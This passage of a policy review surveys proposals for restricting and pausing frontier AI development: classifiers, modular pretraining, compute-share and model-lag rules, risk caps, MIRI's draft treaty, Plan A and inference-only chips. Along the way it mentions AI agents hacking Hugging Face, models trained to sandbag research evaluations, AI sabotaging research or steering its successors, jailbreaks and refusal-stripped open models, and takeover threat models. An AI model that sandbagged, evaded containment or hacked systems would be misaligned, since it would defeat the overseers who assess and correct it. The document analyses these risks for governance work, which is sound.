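These measures all leave the ability in the model. Rathi and Radford point out that jailbreaks that are easy to find still get past classifiers. And once the weights are public, a user can run the model without the classifier. The licence for Kimi K3 expressly permits modification, according to TechInformed. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much either, because people publish "abliterated" copies of open models, edited to remove the refusals. Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on such copies in a pilot test,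 according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point.

### Admitting only vetted users

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had used a blunter restriction. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. The company believed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to use the model first. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 organizations.

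*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI promoted the model's abilities while withholding it as dangerous, and the world then adjusted to much stronger successors. It is fair to suspect Anthropic of marketing, although the article acknowledges that the company's caution may be justified.

Vetting gives defenders time, but how much depends on how soon others catch up. The Decoder reports that the UK's AISI estimated the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. That is too short for defenders who need years to replace old software. Vetting also depends on every approved organization guarding its accounts and the developer guarding the weights.

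Rivals may also copy a restricted model by training their own models on its answers. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to train Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, K3's weakness at hacking is consistent with the accusation. If the accusation is true, Fable's classifiers may have had the unplanned benefit of keeping hacking skill out of the copied material.

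A newer technique could let a company vet users for one subject at a time. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text about viruses always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only part of the time, so most of the specialized knowledge collects in the module. A company could switch the module on for a vetted vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

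Roland and colleagues built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module removed, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as one that had never been trained on that material. But their attack used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. The method needed one training run, whereas training separate filtered models would have taken five, and it still worked at 5 billion parameters. It is probably the most promising current technique for a company that wants to publish a model's weights while withholding some of its capabilities.

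### Restricting agency instead of intelligence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed restricting AI systems' agency, their capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world, rather than their intelligence. A system that explains how a disease spreads can be very intelligent without having goals or taking actions. On this view, the danger of losing control comes mainly from systems that plan and act over long periods, so a rule against powerful autonomous agents would address it more directly than a filter on biology papers.

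It is hard to write a rule that separates agents from other AI systems. A translation program is an easy case because it converts the text it is given and does not choose its output to influence future translations. But a chatbot also uses what it has already written, so one step can build on another. With a longer memory, a web browser and permission to run code, it becomes an agent, but there is no obvious point at which the change happens. Bengio has not defined a precise boundary, and no one else has defined one that a regulator could apply.

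Researchers at Google DeepMind formally define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Checking whether a system meets this definition seems to take expensive experiments on the finished model, but a regulator would want an inexpensive test before training starts. A ban on everything that met the definition would also cover many harmless programs.

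Regulators could instead limit things they can observe, such as how long a model runs unattended or whether it can spend money or reach the internet. Such limits would be cruder but easier to check. They would have to bind users as well as developers, because a user can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and carries out its commands. Anyone can do this once the weights are public. Limits on access can also fail, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

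### Misuse and loss of control

Except for limits on agency, these restrictions mainly address misuse, mostly in subjects already recognized as dangerous. A filter needs a list of terms and a classifier needs examples, so neither offers much protection against a weapon nobody has thought of.

These restrictions are weaker still against a model that misbehaves on its own. O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering works for biology when other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behavior. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This hypothesis fits the results so far. If it's right, deleting every document about lying would not make a model honest.

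Blocking a dangerous skill can contain a badly behaved model as well as a malicious user, provided the block is on. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were out of control, but what they did was hacking, and OpenAI's own measurements suggest that its public safeguards would have made such break-ins far rarer. However, developers will always need some unrestricted copies to measure dangerous skills, and those copies run inside the companies that have the strongest models.

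Restricting one skill also does little to slow general progress, and may even speed up release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, but by June it trusted its classifiers enough to sell a model of the same class to anyone.

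## Limits on using AI and compute to build better AI

A company that keeps one dangerous skill out of its models can still build a stronger model. Several proposals from 2026 would slow development directly by limiting the compute companies use to build their next model, or the AI systems that help them build it. Companies could keep running and selling the models they have.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, offers the fullest set of such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it drafted in about a week after the employees' letter of July 28. The group calls its four options tentative. It would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as the government gains practice, choosing either the compute shares or the model lag but not both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns the options into an economic model and lists what a regulator would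 have to observe to enforce each.

| Rule | Example | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and whether it publishes the safety research |
| Model lag | Researchers use only models at least nine months old | Which models capability research uses |
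| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

### Sending all compute to customers

Under the first option, the government would order frontier companies to stop improving their models, including unreleased ones, and to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Any chips the customers did not need would sit idle. In effect this is a short domestic halt, though the companies would keep earning revenue. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until the government has a rule for resuming training, and thinks the United States could impose it today with almost no preparation.

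The auditor's job is fairly simple because nobody has to judge what a training run is for. But a company could still prepare for the restart by stockpiling AI-generated training data, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The rule also stops any safety research that needs compute. An exception for such research would be desirable, but auditors would then have to decide which experiments qualify.

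### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second option lets research continue on a small budget. It reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI assistants for researchers. That would be a drastic change for the example company in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. Larsen and Dean's own milder scheme, which the AI Futures Project published in November, would cap the capability share at about 15%.

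Most of the slowing comes from reserving a share of compute for customers. Without that reservation, a company could meet a safety minimum with compute that would otherwise have served customers, without cutting its capability research. Gan (2026) likewise argues in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety work delays new capabilities only if its compute comes out of capability research.

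A company could get around the rule by buying data from its own customers. An outside firm could buy inference, use it to generate training data or have the model attempt graded tasks, and sell the results back. On paper, the company would only be serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

A company might also train its models to do badly on tests of AI research, because the government would use the results to decide whether to tighten the limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deception.

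A percentage limit also weakens as a company's total compute grows, even if the company complies. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that half of it normally goes to capability research. Cutting that share to 5% reduces research compute tenfold, but at that growth rate it would return to its original level in about 20 months. The regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set a fixed limit on research compute instead.

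To check the shares, Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the model and the purpose. An independent auditor would verify the log, and the company would publish the totals. On the scheme's website, they concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% (Dean and Larsen, 2026). A 15% cap is easier to police than the 5% that the August proposal leaves for capability research, because the error would exceed that entire 5% if they mean 6% of all compute.

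### Keeping the newest models out of research

The third option limits the AI systems used for research, not compute. A company could train any model it liked, but its researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Today a company's own staff usually get a new model first, but under this rule the public could be using it months before the company's researchers could.

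The lag would delay the point when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own goals. It would also slow progress most where AI contributes most to research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to slow progress very little, which might make it easier for them to accept.

Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. This can be hard, since a model that repairs a database may be helping customers or speeding up the next training run. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about models requires checks on compute, because a company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. The lag also limits the quality of AI assistance but not the quantity, so a company with plenty of compute could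 run many more copies of an old model.

Amodei included a shorter version of this rule in the principles for US legislation he published on November 30. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, an agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

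Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

How much a wait achieves depends on how often new models arrive. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, estimates the interval at three to four months and suggests that automated research might shorten it to one or two, by a conservative estimate. A 14-day wait is about 12% to 16% of a three-to-four-month interval, while a wait of 60 to 90 days is at least half of it. If models came every month or two, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep researchers one to three models behind.

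A company could exploit the word "significantly" by splitting a large gain into several small ones and arguing that none of them triggers the wait. Lawmakers could close this gap by measuring each new model against the last one that completed its waiting period.

### Capping the assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option would cap a company's estimated risk and let the company choose how to reduce it. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a ceiling.

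The 1% a month limit is based on a series of guesses. The AI Futures Project's example assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and about a 40% chance with good regulation. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormously high limit; US aviation rules permit a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

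A risk cap gives companies more flexibility than a limit on compute shares. A company could switch to a less efficient but safer design, pay for more monitoring or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving, and each of these would count in its favor under a risk cap but not under a compute-share limit. According to Gan, compute-share limits fix when capabilities arrive but leave the danger dependent on how well safety research goes, while a risk cap fixes the danger but could cause a delay of years if that research goes badly.

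A company would game this rule by persuading the assessors. Auditors can prove that a company misreported its chips, but it's very hard to prove that an expert's estimate of existential risk was biased. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. And a monthly ceiling gives companies little reason to fund safety research that would produce results only years later.

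In August the AI Futures Project called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal regime. By November its blog had published an argument against relying on a similar rule, under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve such models anyway, and the companies would continue with official approval. Blocking deployment also doesn't stop spies from stealing a company's methods before it deploys anything.

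For now, Westover would prefer a six-month lag, a ban on research with models made after January 2026, or a limit on research compute, perhaps 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026. These are crude proxies for danger, but an auditor can check a date or a quantity. That seems a good reason to put the simpler rules first until someone can measure a frontier model's risk to within a few percentage points.

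### Acting once a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, would prepare restrictions in advance but use them only if needed. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government and industry agree beforehand which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and compute from that research to spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or strengthening society's defenses against misuse. Other research would continue, and capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

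Fist and colleagues offer some illustrations of what a threshold might be, though they stress that these are not proposals:

- a set rate of improvement from one model to the next
- an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption
- the use of AI to make an effective biological weapon with equipment below a certain cost
- a set amount of harm from incidents in which models misbehave

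They do not think automated research justifies such a shift yet. For now, they ask NIST's AI center to write guidelines, including plans to keep the companies commercially viable during a shift. They would support only measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger never arrives, and that do not systematically put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

People who disagree about whether AI capabilities will explode could still agree on a threshold, since those who expect no explosion expect never to reach it. But regulators would need to know how fast unreleased models are improving, and US law requires companies to disclose very little about that. A company near a threshold would have reason to test less thoroughly. Because crossing the threshold would only start a discussion, the company could also lobby against any shift when delay was most dangerous.

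Amodei's principles have more force. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to let evaluators work inside it. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

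Amodei's fifth principle would use this power to control the overall pace of AI development. An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements. It would block models that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even without an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the plan in detail. He has not proposed values for the thresholds.

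The outcome would depend on who writes the requirements and who judges the evidence. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. thezvi also notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another as its real policy.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Most of these schemes favor safety research, so somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and research assistant. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability gains in this way, and a company will always know more about its own projects than the regulator does.

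Compute set aside for safety research could also advance capabilities considerably. When the AI Futures Project modeled its compute shares, it assumed that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% for capability research, doubling the 5% the rule was supposed to allow. Gan finds that committing a constant share of compute to safety, before anyone knows how well the research will work, has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities.

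The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of research that uses compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and then share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

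Companies won't want to run safety experiments on their most valuable code if they have to publish it, so the research may shift toward systems that nobody uses. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for more. It would start with a share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked. Publishing an accidental breakthrough removes the company's private advantage, but it also gives the breakthrough to everyone, including developers abroad.

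A lag on research models runs into the same problem. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. A strict lag would deny safety researchers the best available models, but an exemption for safety research would tempt companies to label capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the lag with a published share of compute for safety research and banning safety research on the rest. Auditors could then treat any research outside the published share as capability research.

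### Too weak, or unnecessary

Some critics think these rules would allow most of what they are meant to prevent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Larsen and Dean estimate that their own scheme would gain about a year, which they say is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to spend that year preparing something more durable.

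Others doubt that Anthropic would support the strong version of the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. That is nearly the opposite of Amodei's fifth principle. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on all five principles one of his top priorities.

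Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it does suggest that even a short delay can be useful. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, so the company remains free to drop them.

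The opposite objection is that automated research may not be dangerous, or even especially fast. Fist and colleagues found good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but much less that this speeds up progress overall. In August, Anthropic's own measurements showed an acceleration, but those of the research group Epoch AI did not. Shortages of compute or data could hold progress back even after AI does all the research. Skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. The Institute for Progress team takes the dangers seriously but says the case for them relies more on qualitative argument than on measurement.

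Some also question Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company issued its warning in June, days after confidentially filing to go public.

The evidence on speed has since moved toward the companies' view. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That is a large effect, but it is far from a runaway process and doesn't show that the resulting models will be harder to control. If the speedup grows no larger, a model lag would slow progress relatively little, and the Institute for Progress's thresholds might never be reached. A 5% limit on capability research would still hold progress back just as much.

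## Proposals to halt frontier development

A company limited to using 5% of its compute for capability research will still eventually build a stronger model. People who want a halt think nobody should build one until the danger is much better understood. By late 2026 they had three fairly detailed designs: the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" from July 2026, and the "hardwired pause" that a group of academics proposed in October. All three depend on the United States and China agreeing to stop together.

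### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, sets out fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. Its central rule sorts training runs by compute:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
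- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

The treaty bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations. People could keep using weights that are already public, but could not improve those models much.

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would apply to training runs above 10^24 operations, which is below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error, and they call it a guess.

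The limit is only useful if governments know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Sixteen chips outside the system would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to cheat would have to gather many more. The drafters expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes even a complete stop to chip production as feasible, because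 so few plants and suppliers are involved.

The most contentious articles restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

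The drafters propose restricting research, which they say is normally a bad idea, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train its equal without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But the drafters concede that a handful of people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

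People could still legally use existing chatbots, and companies could work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and other applications that don't advance general abilities. The technical body could also approve runs above 10^24 for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

The treaty has no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later worked toward superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Countries that never joined would face the same treatment.

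One assumption in the draft is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so it seemed safe to let people keep running them. METR estimates that AI now speeds up its own development considerably, so a treaty that took effect today would still allow the use of models that can do some of the research it prohibits. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that once such models exist, a halt has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures than those in their draft.

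### Why the drafters reject cheaper plans

Scher and colleagues argue against the least disruptive alternative, which is to let development continue and stop it when the danger becomes obvious. They say the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a halt timed for the last safe moment could easily come too late. A later halt would also be harder to carry out, because chips will have spread and governments may have built secret data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates how hard developments of this kind would be to reverse. It rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse and the release of autonomous models as almost impossible.

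A halt that covered fewer countries would also be less burdensome, but it wouldn't last. The drafters think an American halt might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries might gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. A shorter worldwide halt is a stronger alternative to their plan. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they ask for an open-ended treaty because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Leaders could end a long halt early, but they would have to negotiate again to extend a short one.

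Some researchers hope that a short pause will be enough because AI can take over the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. This is the most disputable step in their case, since it concerns systems that did not exist when they wrote. The experiment in which Anthropic's models outdid two human safety researchers is some evidence against their argument, but the models were working on a problem with a score to improve, and much of alignment research has no such score.

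### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies on the hope that MIRI rejects. In its year-by-year scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, other governments pursue their own interests, and superintelligence is delayed from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *A short summary of AI 2040* describe the sequence:

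1. The United States and China declare their chips and move them into data centers that each side can audit. New training stops worldwide while they negotiate.
2. In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies have to publish their algorithms but not their weights.
3. In the mid-2030s development stops again, at roughly the level of the best human minds. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside sealed data centers.
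4. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons.

Plan A would therefore halt development at two points and allow supervised progress between them. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's term for this, a "verified slowdown".

The AI Futures Project considered a complete and lasting shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but rejected it mainly because it doubts a treaty would last. Alexander points to the START nuclear treaties, which held for decades but expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his account barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after ten years without progress, the race would resume with the alignment problem unsolved and perhaps with worse relations between the powers.

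Hidden chips are another reason not to wait too long. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military AI. Both numbers come from modeling, and 98.5% is very precise for a search nobody has attempted. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because any hidden stock becomes more valuable the longer everyone else pauses, and better algorithms let the same chips do more.

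MIRI's draft treaty would forbid anyone to publish a better training method, while Plan A would require companies to publish it. Publication would let both governments see what is coming and ban what they dislike, and it would keep any company from profiting much by developing a method first. It would also give the method to any secret project, but Plan A accepts this because it expects the supervised projects to stay far ahead.

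The plan also involves building many more data centers, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. To reduce that danger, the scenario would put China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. The scheme is ingenious, but it is hard to picture either government agreeing to it. According to the *Short summary*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building the extra data centers is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, verification works and the threat of destruction is reliable.

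### The hardwired pause

Under the third design, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a model but restrict some of the operations needed to train one. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on the idea in early October. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

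The strictest version builds an approved model's structure and weights into the circuits, so the chip can run nothing else. Such chips already exist, but few people want hardware that goes out of date with the next model. Three of the paper's authors point out in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback, because there would be no next model for years. A pause would therefore make the chips used to enforce it more profitable.

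Inference-only chips also block one route to recursive self-improvement. A model running on them could still write code and propose better algorithms, but neither it nor its owners could use the chips to train a successor.

The transition is the hard part because millions of existing chips can train models. Until inference-only chips replace them, governments would have to register nearly all of them and check how their owners use them. Fithian thinks this is manageable because cheating would have to be on such a large scale. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and by his account all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheat would have to run that many chips for months while hiding what they were for.

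That reassurance weakens over time. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. The gain would probably slow, since researchers find many improvements through large experiments that the pause would prevent. But the hardwired pause works by controlling hardware, and the proposal itself makes the pause's length, "a decade or more", depend on how fast training becomes more efficient, so ten years looks optimistic without some limit on research.

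| Design | What it stops | What it leaves running | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; large changes to existing models; research on better training methods and AI chips | Existing models, small training runs, narrow applications, monitored chip production | No end date, possibly decades |
| Plan A | All new training at first; later, anything above a ceiling that rises and then stops at the level of top human experts | Existing models, then stronger ones under audit; published research; new data centers | Until about 2040 |
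| Hardwired pause | Production of training-capable chips; training of new frontier models | Approved models on inference-only chips; possibly some declared scientific training under international control | About ten years |

### How a halt would end

Most advocates of a halt want development to resume eventually, but they have written far less about restarting it than about stopping it. *What happens after we stop AI* deliberately leaves the question until after the halt, because more people can agree on stopping than on what should follow. That approach may win more political support, but a government asked to sign an agreement will want to know what conditions would allow development to resume.

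In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties surveyed includes a condition that would end it altogether. They mainly set out what happens when a dissatisfied country wants to leave.

The simplest way to end a moratorium is to set an expiry date, perhaps with a vote on renewal. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, and governments are used to such clauses. But the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe to develop, and developers who expected no renewal would spend the last years preparing to race each other.

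A council of experts could judge more directly whether development is safe to resume, if governments could agree on what to ask it. They might ask it to estimate the probability that unrestricted development would kill everyone within 25 years. A government more worried about unemployment, or more willing to take risks, could reject the answer, and many would hesitate to give a council that much power over their economies. Governments might instead require that specific research problems be solved before the halt ends, such as proving mathematically that an AI system meets a safety requirement. Finke warns that whatever the condition, companies with money at stake will work to satisfy its wording, while others may try to prolong the halt after development has become safe.

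Finke recommends combining a fixed-term treaty with a new organization, founded at the start, that would work out the conditions for resuming development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The organization would know more than today's negotiators do, but its members might fail to agree. A deadlock would then end the halt too early if the treaty's limits lapse by default, or could make it permanent if they continue by default.

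Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until an Executive Council decides to relax it. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The evidence for relaxing the halt might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the systems, but the draft leaves the details open. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place for reasons unrelated to safety, and a country that was behind when development stopped would have an obvious motive to do so.

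Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty with no termination clause can still dissolve it at any time if they all agree. In narrow circumstances, one party can also leave because conditions have fundamentally changed. Finke gives the example of a country outside the treaty with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

The two documents also differ on how much notice a departing country should give. Finke suggests four months, because builders have finished a frontier data center in about that time and members need to be able to respond before an outsider overtakes them. MIRI proposes 12 months, to give the remaining members time to take away the departing country's chips. The choice depends on whether the drafters worry more about countries outside the agreement or about members that leave it.

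A halt could also end suddenly if someone cheated. *AI breakout time* (2026) borrows an idea from the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, that means setting the limit low enough that the world has time to react when someone breaks it. A freeze at today's frontier would give less warning than MIRI's cap. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the most, perhaps a decade or more by MIRI's estimate, but the world would also lose the AI services it has now. The hardwired pause would give some of that extra warning with less sacrifice, since a country that had replaced its training chips would need to make new ones before it could race.

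Fear of cheating could end the treaty even without proof. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may someday have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they ended it, development would restart in a hurry, and any accumulated stock of unused chips and ideas could make it even faster.

### Is anything less than a halt enough?

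Proponents of a halt argue that nothing less will suffice, because training produces abilities that nobody specified or can fully list in advance, and safety tests can't begin until a model exists. In their view, a rule that permits the next model whenever the last one passed its tests will, at some unknown step, permit one that nobody can control. If a single such mistake could be fatal, developers have to stop well before the step where they expect to make it.

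This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it is much less useful for choosing where to stop. Nobody knows that 10^24 operations is safe either, and the dozens of models that had passed that mark by mid-2025 had not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would answer that improved methods will get more out of the same compute. That is true, but it makes the research ban at least as important as the compute limit.

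Unpredictability also comes in degrees. A developer who takes small steps and tests after each one can't overshoot as far as one who takes large steps, which is one argument for Plan A's rising ceiling. Whether small steps are safe enough depends on whether AIs just short of superintelligence would be aligned or could be controlled. Alexander believes that sealed data centers, constant monitoring and human guards could contain AIs as capable as the best human experts, though not a superintelligence. MIRI's drafters think it unlikely that early expert-level AIs will be either aligned or controllable. The Hugging Face attack lends some support to MIRI's view, though OpenAI's test sandbox was much weaker than the facilities Plan A describes.

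The AI Futures Project considers the choice between a full shutdown and Plan A a close one. In passages that the *Short summary* quotes, it recommends a full shutdown to anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and stronger AIs would add little to safety, and Plan A to anyone who thinks the deal would be shaky and stronger AIs would help. It thinks even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

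Critics also object that a halt would forgo AI's benefits. Alexander thinks stronger AI could bring a cure for cancer by 2035 and help with dangers such as engineered pandemics, which would keep accumulating during a halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". MIRI's drafters admit that their treaty would forgo real benefits, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would postpone those benefits to avoid it. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably decide otherwise.

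The objection about power is harder to answer. A worldwide halt needs people who can inspect data centers, question researchers, forbid publications and, in MIRI's draft, authorize force. The draft gives the most authority to the United States and China. Any member may act against a suspected violator on "credible evidence," and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward. Since the council works by consensus, either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft prohibits using such actions to seize territory or change a government, but that offers little protection if the strongest members can't be held to it.

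Scher and colleagues reply that not halting would be worse, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison favors a halt if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, a halt would introduce powers of inspection and censorship immediately to prevent a tyranny that may never happen.

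A halt could increase the power of companies as well as governments. The hardwired pause would protect the owners of approved models from new competitors for a decade, and its proponents warn in Mint that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

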